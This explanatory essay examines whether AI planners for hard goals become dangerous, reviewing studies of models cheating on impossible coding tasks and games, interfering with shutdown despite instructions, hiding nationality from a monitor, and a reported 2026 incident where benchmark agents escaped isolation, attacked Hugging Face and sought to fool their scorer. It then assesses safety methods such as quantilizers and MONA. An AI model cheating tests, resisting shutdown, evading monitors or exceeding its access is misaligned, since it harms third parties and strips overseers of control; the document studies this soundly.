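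One of its comparisons is relevant to that question. When models could submit several times and see which tests had failed, their average cheating rate on contradictory SWE-bench tasks rose from 33% to 38%. The researchers suggest that models may be more inclined to cheat after honest attempts fail. But extra submissions also give a model more chances to find a cheat that works, so the rise only modestly supports this explanation.

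### How much the instructions matter

Small changes in wording can greatly change these rates. On contradictory LiveCodeBench tasks, GPT-5 cheated 92% of the time with loose instructions and 1% of the time with the strictest. With OpenAI's o3, the strict version reduced cheating from over 85% to 33%. On the original problems, which models could solve honestly, the choice of instructions had no statistically significant effect on performance.

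The strict instructions helped less on SWE-bench, where GPT-5's cheating rate fell only from 66% to 54%. Letting models flag a task for human attention and end the run worked better. It cut GPT-5's rate from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%, though the rate for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 changed much less. In tests by Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues, a similar option greatly reduced cheating by OpenAI's and xAI's models, but the other models cheated about as much as before or slightly more.

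These results favour Turner's view that a planner's psychology matters. One model cheated almost always under one set of instructions and almost never under the other, though the task and the available cheats were the same. A model that reports a faulty test and stops gives up its chance of success to avoid doing something forbidden, as Turner's safe planner does when no safe plan works.

But prohibitions are less reliable than you might conclude from that 1%. Roth and colleagues found that explicitly forbidding cheating reduced it in all five models but didn't eliminate it. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues also tried telling models which specific cheat to avoid. They warn that this would probably work less well in practice, since developers usually don't know every possible cheat in advance.

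### Whether more capable systems cheat more

The evidence is mixed on whether more capable models cheat more. In *ImpossibleBench*, they generally did on the SWE-bench tasks, but two newer Claude models cheated less than the older Claude Sonnet 3.7. In *SpecBench*, stronger models had smaller gaps, presumably because they were better at writing working software. Roth and colleagues ranked twelve models on 21 games and found little connection between how well a model played and how often it cheated. Claude Sonnet 4.6 won the most games without cheating (58.3%) and cheated in 9.5% of its runs, while the weakest player, Google's Gemma 4 31B, won 39.6% and cheated in 9.0%.

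The type of training seems to matter more. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues compared four pairs of open models. In each pair, developers had made the second model by training the first with reinforcement learning for reasoning. The eight test settings included a salesperson who could reach a quota by recording invalid sales, and a customer-service agent who could hide the feedback link from angry customers. The extra training made cheating 32% to 170% more frequent across the four pairs. The average increase was 43% in settings unrelated to coding and 301% in coding settings, where cheating became about four times as common.

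This fits the earlier point that rewarding correct results rewards dishonest shortcuts as much as sound work. The researchers couldn't tell whether the models had learned particular cheats in training or a general style of reasoning that led to them. Some of the increase may also come from greater competence, because some of the original models couldn't get far enough in the complicated settings to cheat.

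Letting a model reason longer had a weaker effect. All six models in that comparison cheated more at high effort than at low, but the difference was within the margin of error for three of them. Each model also had at least one setting in which more reasoning led to less cheating. The two Claude models cheated as much or more with no reasoning, so some cheating doesn't seem to come from careful thought about how to win.

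### One model, three measurements

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems for dangerous capabilities, had trouble measuring OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol because the model cheated so often. METR usually reports a *time horizon*, the length of task, in the time a skilled person would need, that a model completes half the time. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, the evaluation has over 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day. METR (2026) found that the result depended mostly on how it scored the cheating:

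| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counts as failure (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out of the data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counts as success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range METR considers reliable |

METR doesn't regard any of these as a robust measure of what GPT-5.6 Sol can do. METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a method the task forbids. GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest detected cheating rate of any public model that METR had tested with the same software. METR adds that such rates can depend on the prompts and the wording of the tasks.

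The first and last figures differ by a factor of more than twenty. Of these results, this gap is the closest to a measurement of Turner's alignment tax, but it may overstate the tax, because a model that cheated might have solved some of the tasks honestly if it had tried.

When METR excluded the attempts that involved cheating, it had no data for several informative long tasks, so the model must have cheated every time it tried them. That would fit the prediction about difficulty, but it is only weak evidence, because METR hasn't published cheating rates by task length and designed the evaluation to measure capability.

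METR found it reassuring that the misbehaviour was so easy to see, since this suggests that OpenAI would also notice more serious problems. It would be more worried if future models seemed much better behaved, because they might have learned to avoid detection. OpenAI had already told METR of incidents in which the model tried to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misalignment. A falling rate of cheating would therefore be hard to interpret without some way to look inside the model. (OpenAI had to approve METR's account before publication, though METR says that this didn't change its conclusions.)

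### Shutdown and replacement

Instrumental convergence also predicts that AI systems will resist human control, which goes well beyond cheating on a test. The best-known experiments on this come from Palisade Research, an AI safety organisation that had also found reasoning models cheating at chess. Its 2025 shutdown study covered more than 100,000 trials with 13 models. According to the summary in *Existential Indifference* (2026), several models, including GPT-5, Grok 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, interfered with a shutdown mechanism to finish a task. The highest rate of interference was 97%, even though the instructions explicitly told the models not to interfere.

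The models behaved as Turner's theorem would lead one to expect from an agent with an unfinished task. But they may not have worked out that survival was useful, since a strong habit of completing tasks, which reward training would encourage, could produce the same behaviour. The reason makes little difference to someone trying to switch the system off, but it matters for predicting what the system would do elsewhere. A system that resisted only out of a habit of finishing tasks might stop resisting once the task was done, while one with a general preference for staying on would not. The 97% figure is also weak evidence about a typical model, because it is the highest rate and not an average. The experiment shows that resistance occurs, but it did not establish that resistance grows with the difficulty of the task.

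Other tests check more directly for a self-preservation motive. In one setting from Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues, an AI sorts a user's email and decides which messages are worth reading. One message recommends replacing the AI with a better email assistant. The researchers compare how often the AI hides this message with how often it hides a similar one about a different product, so that a general tendency to hide advertising doesn't count as self-preservation. This setting wasn't among the three that models exploited most.

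Roth and colleagues told some models that their existence depended on winning and that they would be replaced if they lost. This hardly changed the rate of cheating, though the Claude and Gemini models cheated less under such pressure. If the models had been cheating in order to survive, the threat should have made them cheat more. But the models may not have believed the threat.

### The attack on Hugging Face

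In July 2026, AI agents took unsanctioned action on a much larger scale. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which each agent must break into a program through one specified weakness. The agents were supposed to be isolated from each other and from the outside world. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 of them had set up or joined an unauthorised message board and sent over 70,000 messages and files. About 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

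They seem to have attacked it mainly to learn how the benchmark's automated scorer worked. They had already found a way to produce the required answers, but they believed the scorer would also check how an agent had got its answer, and they hoped to find out how to fool it. At least a fifth of the agents the investigators studied were interested in tampering with records of their own actions. Where they gave a reason, it was to deceive the scorer, not people.

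Task difficulty was a large factor in the cheating. Roughly 30–40% of the ExploitGym targets can't be broken into through the specified weakness, and the agents that looked for ways to cheat usually had one of these impossible tasks. But the investigators studied only agents that used the message board, so they have no cheating rate for agents with possible tasks to compare against.

Opportunity also mattered. Even if OpenAI launched only 20,000 agents and a third of them had impossible tasks, well over 6,000 agents were in that position, and most never joined the board. But of the 533 agents active on the board during the attack, over 90% quickly took part. They recognised that the attack was outside their task and unethical, but they thought it would help the group's research and were generally inclined to help their peers. Some ran experiments that would probably make them fail their own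 tasks. An agent that cared only about its own score wouldn't have done that, so their motives were more complex than a paperclip maximiser's.

The attack resembles Bensinger's premise 2 in some ways. To reach the modest goal of passing a test, agents gained access to other people's computers, recruited help and tried to disable the check that stood in their way. The instructions allowed only the specified weakness and warned that any other approach would fail. That warning gave agents a reason to hide their methods, so a rule backed by an automated check became another obstacle to get around.

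Yet the break-in produced nothing that helped the agents fool the scorer, and activity dropped as runs ended and the lack of results became clear. Bensinger's thought experiment would leave out the attack because it failed, but in practice failed plans can also do harm, and developers will see many more of them.

The attack also shouldn't be treated as typical of AI systems. About 95% of the agents were copies of an internal research model that OpenAI didn't intend to release and that the investigators describe as highly persistent. The rest were GPT-5.6 Sol with its safeguards against hacking switched off for the evaluation. The scale of the communication and the attack is well documented, but the account of the agents' motives is less certain. The investigators couldn't run the research model themselves, and they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse around 1,300 very long transcripts.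 They acknowledge that it made mistakes and might have presented the agents too charitably.

### Failures without a consistent aim

AI systems also fail at hard tasks in ways that serve no purpose at all. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, asked whether failures look more like consistent pursuit of the wrong goal or like confusion. They gave models the same question at least 30 times and divided the error into two parts:

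$$\text{error}=\text{bias}^2+\text{variance}\qquad\qquad \text{incoherence}=\frac{\text{variance}}{\text{error}}$$

A model that always gives the same wrong answer has high bias, and one that gives a different wrong answer each time has high variance. The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, two OpenAI models and the Qwen3 family on science questions, general knowledge, coding tasks and questions about AI safety.

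Hägele and colleagues found that the longer a model reasoned or the more actions it took, the more incoherent its errors became. Long reasoning might just be a sign of a hard question, so they also compared longer and shorter attempts at the same question. The longer attempts were still more incoherent, although they were about as accurate. Larger Qwen3 models were more consistent on easy questions but tended to be less consistent on the hardest ones, though that trend was noisy. The researchers conclude that future AI failures may look more like industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a bad goal.

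This is evidence against the idea that an AI planner would never lose sight of its target. An AI that becomes more erratic the longer it works is less likely to complete a secret project lasting months. But the study bears less on Bensinger's argument than its conclusion suggests, because it analyses errors and he is concerned with successes. On the coding tasks, for example, a cheat that passes the tests doesn't count as an error.

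The measure also captures how consistent a model's results are, which is different from how consistent its aims are. If a model passes a particular coding test with probability $p$, its error on that test is $1-p$ and its variance is $p(1-p)$, so its incoherence, the variance divided by the error, is $p$. A model that never passes would score zero, meaning perfectly coherent, even if it failed for a different reason every time. An agent that always wanted to fool a scorer and only sometimes managed it would look partly incoherent.

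Hägele and colleagues think their results make research on reward hacking and badly specified goals relatively more important. The July attack fits that view better than the idea that AI failures resemble industrial accidents. Many of the agents' transcripts ran to millions of tokens, and the agents sometimes got in each other's way or came into conflict. But they kept trying to fool the scorer for several days, assigning each other tasks and building shared tools to do it.

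## Whether the search can be confined to safe plans

Developers can limit which plans a planner can choose. Bensinger grants that some safe plans for fast whole-brain emulation exist, but he writes in the list on MIRI's website that any such restriction would have to be part of how the planner works. An AI that had merely learned to act restricted during training might stop doing so when it began work on emulation.

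Every restriction may lower the chance of success, a loss that Turner calls the alignment tax. Bensinger's argument depends on how quickly this loss grows as the goal gets harder. A rule that barely affects the chance of success on a coding task could make emulation impossible.

### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at MIRI, proposed the *quantilizer* in a paper for a 2016 conference. It starts from a *baseline*, a trusted distribution over plans, such as the plans a person would be likely to carry out. The quantilizer ranks these plans by their expected success at the goal, then picks at random from the top fraction $q$. If $q$ is 1, it copies the baseline. As $q$ approaches zero, it behaves more like a maximiser.

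*Embedded Agency* compares this to picking from a heap of apples with one rotten apple in it. Suppose there are a million apples and the rotten one looks best. A maximiser always takes it, but a quantilizer with $q=0.01$ picks at random from the 10,000 best-looking apples, so it takes the rotten one only once in 10,000 tries on average, even if nobody knows which apple is rotten.

In general, the top fraction has a total baseline probability of $q$, so choosing only from it makes each plan at most $1/q$ times as likely as before. Write $b(p)$ for the baseline probability of plan $p$, $Q(p)$ for the probability that the quantilizer picks it, and $c(p)$ for the harm it would do, which can't be negative. Then

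$$\sum_p Q(p)\,c(p)\;\le\;\frac{1}{q}\sum_p b(p)\,c(p)$$

Expected harm is at most $1/q$ times the baseline's, even for kinds of harm nobody has thought of. According to MIRI's *New paper* (2015), Taylor also proved that quantilizers are the best of the methods that limit harm this way.

Yudkowsky worried that a planner that settles for "good enough" might build a maximiser. MIRI points out that a quantilizer would be less likely to build one if doing so were very unusual under its baseline. The same applies to seizing control of resources.

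For a moderately hard goal, the bound is useful. If one baseline plan in a million causes a catastrophe and $q$ is 0.01, the chance of catastrophe is at most one in ten thousand. But if the baseline reaches the goal only once in $10^{12}$ tries, a quantilizer with $q=0.01$ succeeds at most once in ten billion tries. To succeed reliably, it needs a $q$ of about $10^{-12}$. The bound on the chance of catastrophe is then $10^{12}\times10^{-6}$, or a million, which is uninformative because no probability can exceed 1.

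This illustrates Bensinger's argument about hard goals. A quantilizer is safe because it mostly picks from ordinary plans, but ordinary plans almost never reach a hard goal. Requiring success therefore excludes the plans that made the baseline trustworthy. With $q=10^{-12}$, the quantilizer picks only from successful plans, as Bensinger's button does.

A useless bound doesn't mean disaster is likely, because all the successful plans might be safe. But as in the example of the seized computers, a harmful method that is very rare in the baseline can still account for most of the successes.

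### Imitating human plans

*Quantilizers and Generative Models*, a LessWrong post, suggests getting the baseline from a language model trained on human writing. People could prompt the model to describe how a good person would accomplish the task. Using its first answer would be imitation, the case where $q$ is 1. The post concludes that this would probably be nearly as safe as a human but not much more powerful.

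Asking for an extremely capable good person would help somewhat but also raise the risk, since the model might describe a biologist whose wonderful invention happened to make engineered pandemics more likely. Generating many answers and using the best one, which is roughly what a quantilizer does, makes unusual authors more likely, and one of these might be a deceptive AI posing as a brilliant biologist.

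Selection also takes a lot of computation, since taking the best of a trillion answers supplies only about 40 bits of optimisation. A commenter on the post suggested avoiding some of this computation by training another model on the selected answers, but was more worried that the original training data might not be safe.

Checking the baseline would be hard too. To be 95% confident that fewer than one plan in a million was catastrophic, developers would have to examine about three million plans at random and find no catastrophic ones. For the very hard goal, a guarantee of one in ten thousand would require a baseline rate of at most one in $10^{16}$. Nobody could test that by sampling. (Another commenter noted that the guarantee also disappears if there is no limit to how harmful a plan can be. Counting catastrophes avoids this problem, because each plan either causes one or doesn't.)

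Developers might reach harder goals without selecting stranger plans by running many copies of an AI that imitates people for a long time. A thousand copies working at ten times human speed would do 10,000 person-years of work in a year. This only helps if the copies still imitate people accurately once their work goes beyond anything people have written, which Bensinger and Byrnes doubt.

### Penalties for side effects and power

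A developer can also let the planner consider every plan but lower the score of plans that change the world too much. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (Turner, 2022) describes one version, called attainable utility preservation, which rewards the AI for its task but penalizes it for changing how well it could do a range of other tasks. For example, a factory robot would be penalized for spilling paint because the spill makes it harder to achieve the many goals that involve a clean floor.

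Surprisingly, the method led to careful and effective behaviour even when the other tasks were random. This is probably because power helps with many goals, which is the fact behind Turner's theorem. A plan that gains a lot of power changes the AI's ability to do almost any set of tasks, so the penalty can apply to it without anyone having to define power.

Turner tested the method in toy gridworlds and in more complex environments based on Conway's Game of Life, a simulation in which patterns of cells evolve by fixed rules. In the complex environments, avoiding side effects didn't reduce performance on the intended task. He says he has no approach that reliably prevents AI from seeking power.

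These tests don't show what the penalty would cost on a goal that requires large changes. Suppose, in a simplified version, the planner gives each plan the score

$$\text{score}=\text{chance of success}-\lambda\times\text{impact}$$

where $\lambda$ is the strength of the penalty, and doing nothing scores zero. A takeover works 99% of the time and has an impact of 1,000. A modest project has an impact of 10 and works half the time. The planner then prefers the modest project to both the takeover and doing nothing as long as $\lambda$ is between about 0.0005 and 0.05, so the developer has plenty of room for error.

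If the modest project works only once in 10,000 tries, no value of $\lambda$ makes the AI choose it. Any penalty strong enough to prevent the takeover also makes doing nothing better than the modest project, so the AI can be safe only by doing nothing. With these impacts, the range of workable penalties disappears when the modest project's chance of success drops below about 1%, because the project then achieves less per unit of impact than the takeover does.

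Fast emulation would itself greatly change what people and AI systems could do. Developers would have to exempt that change from the penalty without exempting dangerous uses of emulation.

### Short-sighted training with far-sighted approval

Dangerous plans often include steps that are useful only later, such as disabling a camera in order to cheat. Reinforcement learning normally encourages such steps, because it credits each action with the rewards that follow. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind tested a way to remove this incentive, called MONA (myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval).

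A MONA agent learns to choose the action $a$ that does best in its current situation $s$ by the sum

$$r^{I}(s,a)+r^{A}(s,a)$$

where $r^I$ is the immediate reward and $r^A$ is an overseer's estimate of how much the action will help later. The overseer has to make this estimate without seeing what the action leads to. The agent can still learn long plans, but only ones made of steps that the overseer expects to be useful. It gains nothing in training from disabling the camera unless the overseer thinks that this is a good idea.

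In one experiment, a Gemini model wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. Under ordinary training, it learned to write correct but very simple tests, and then code that passed them without solving the problem. The model trained with MONA earned less reward in training, but its code did better on tests the model hadn't seen.

In another, a model rewrote loan applications to remove the applicant's nationality and then decided whether to approve them using only the rewritten text. The researchers had constructed the data so that nationality always predicted the right decision, while cash flow predicted it only 70% of the time. Ordinary training taught the model to encode nationality in the tone of its rewrites. It described an English applicant's finances more harshly than a Welsh applicant's identical finances, and a monitor checking for mentions of nationality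 rarely flagged the text. The model trained with MONA didn't do this, and it scored about as well as is possible without knowing the nationality.

The cheating returned when Farquhar and colleagues based approval on outcomes. They had a fixed model finish the task after each rewrite and used its score as the approval. The rewriting model learned to influence the fixed model's decisions through tone. Overseers therefore can't improve their judgement just by watching what happens next, which is how people usually learn whether a plan was good.

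The third experiment used a small grid where an agent is supposed to push one block into a hole in view of a camera. It can cheat by blocking the camera and pushing in two blocks. Heath (2026) reports in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, using the project's released data, that an ordinary agent cheated 91.5% of the time. An agent trained with MONA and perfect approval never cheated, and did the task as intended 99.9% of the time.

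Real overseers aren't perfect, so Heath replaced the perfect approval with a learned model. His best agent never cheated either, but it did the task properly only 11.9% of the time. It had at most a few thousand training steps, compared with about a million in the original work, so it may have needed more training. An agent that can barely do the task also provides little evidence that a competent one would be safe.

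MONA's main drawback is that the agent won't learn good strategies its overseer can't appreciate. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of "Move 37", which the program AlphaGo played against the Go champion Lee Sedol. Top players first thought it was a blunder and later recognised it as brilliant. An agent trained with MONA would probably never have found it.

In theory, MONA need not reduce performance, because Farquhar and colleagues prove that a MONA agent with ideal approval performs as well as possible. But the overseer's foresight is likely to be worst for goals that nobody has reached. In the grid experiment, an agent with a less accurate overseer had to plan further ahead to do well, and planning further ahead made cheating more likely. Developers with a very hard goal would likewise be tempted to let the AI plan further ahead.

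Farquhar and colleagues don't recommend MONA for present systems, because people can usually detect and correct their cheating. They also say it doesn't prevent tricks that work in a single step, such as code that recognises the expected tests and returns the right answers. An agent may even have reason to mislead the overseer about its current step. MONA's safety is therefore limited by how well the overseer judges individual steps.

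### Checking a plan before using it

People could let an AI search without restrictions, then examine its plan before carrying it out. The best reason to hope this would work is that checking a solution is often easier than finding one. A proof that took years to find may take a day to check. Farquhar and colleagues rely on this difference when they discuss how to design approval. Requiring overseers to know how they would finish the task themselves would be very safe, but it would exclude too many good ideas. The researchers expect it will often be better to let overseers approve any step they can see is useful.

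A plan selected to look good may be one that the checker misjudges. Suppose a checker catches 99% of harmful plans, and a planner produces only harmful plans. Each plan then has a 1% chance of getting through. If the planner can submit a new plan after every rejection, the chance that at least one gets through is 63% after 100 attempts and over 99% after 500, even though the checker's accuracy hasn't changed.

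Stopping to investigate after the first rejection would keep the risk at 1%. But checkers also reject good plans, and they would probably do so more often when the goal is hard and the good plans look strange. Each false alarm would halt a project that was going well.

Training a planner to pass its checker is even riskier. Farquhar and colleagues imagine an AI that is supposed to earn money and discovers that it can do so by sending ransomware. A scanner would catch the malicious code at first. If developers used the scanner's alerts as a training signal, the AI might learn to compress the code so that the scanner missed it. They compare this to breeding bacteria that resist a weak antibiotic. Developers can reduce this danger by keeping some checks out of training, though they will be tempted to use every check that improves the results.

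Adding more checkers helps if they make different mistakes. Two independent checkers that each miss 1% of harmful plans would together miss one in 10,000, but two copies of the same AI could easily miss the same ones. AI checkers might also side with the planner, as the agents that attacked Hugging Face helped one another. A more knowledgeable checker might notice cheating but not report it. Farquhar and colleagues suggest that overseers might ask a prediction market how well a loan application would turn out. But traders could notice the hidden nationality and correctly predict a high score without mentioning that the AI had cheated.

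Plans are also much harder to check than proofs, because their safety depends on everything they would cause, including the effects of technology that doesn't exist yet. The most dependable rule would be to reject any plan the checkers can't understand, even if they see nothing wrong with it. If they understood too little, they would then fail to reach the goal rather than put people in danger.

If people accept only plans they can understand, their chance of success depends on how many successful plans are understandable. If one successful plan in a million is clear enough to follow, finding it takes about 20 more bits of selection. A blind search would have to try about a million times as many plans, but a capable planner could aim for clarity from the start. If no plan for fast emulation is clear enough, following the rule means giving up the goal.

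### Dividing a hard goal into modest steps

People could work toward fast emulation in steps, asking first for a better brain scanner, then for a working model of an insect's brain, and so on. Suppose the very hard goal, which the baseline reaches once in $10^{12}$ tries, consists of twelve steps that each succeed one time in ten. If people can tell whether each step has worked before starting the next, they need about 120 tries on average instead of a trillion.

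Dividing the goal also makes the quantilizer's bound useful again. With $q=0.1$, a quantilizer can succeed at every step. If one baseline plan in a million is catastrophic at each step, the chance of catastrophe is at most one in 100,000 per step, or about one in 8,000 for the whole project. The bound for the undivided goal was a million, which was useless because a probability can't exceed one. Dividing the goal is probably the best answer to Bensinger's argument about hard goals, because a planner may never need an extraordinary plan if ordinary plans can reach the next step.

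But the one-in-8,000 figure covers only harm from individual steps. If a choice at each step can become up to ten times as likely, a particular sequence of twelve choices can become up to $10^{12}$ times as likely. If the harm comes from a combination of individually harmless choices, the bound is as useless as it was for the undivided goal. MIRI reports that ordinary quantilizers do badly in repeated games. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* extends the method to sequences of decisions, but it assumes that the costs at different steps are independent.

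Resources can easily build up in this way. If a project increases its computing power by 10% at each step, no single increase looks alarming, but after 100 steps it has nearly 14,000 times its original amount. A penalty based only on the change from the previous step would not reflect this buildup. A penalty based on the change since the start would, but it would also penalise growth that the project needs.

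MONA helps here because training gives the AI no reason to use one step to prepare a trick for a later one. But Farquhar and colleagues say that each step should be safely smaller than any that could have an unacceptably dangerous effect, and that this may be a severe limit for strongly superhuman systems.

The planner can also change through repeated training. In the comments on *Quantilizers and Generative Models*, a reader proposed feeding a model's best work back into its training, so that what counted as fairly good biology research for that model would gradually improve. The post's author replied that there could be a continuous path from an average human to a very dangerous AI. A planner that becomes slightly less human-like with each round of training may be nothing like a person after a thousand rounds.

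Even if every step is safe, the project may end up with the dangerous capabilities that premise 1 describes. But dividing the goal into steps can weaken premise 2, because each plan is small enough to succeed without taking over anything, and people can stop between steps if they notice a problem.

Not every goal can be divided like this. People can tell when a scanner has improved, but they might see no sign of progress toward a missing idea about how brains work until somebody has all of it. A day's review after each of a thousand steps would also add nearly three years to the project.
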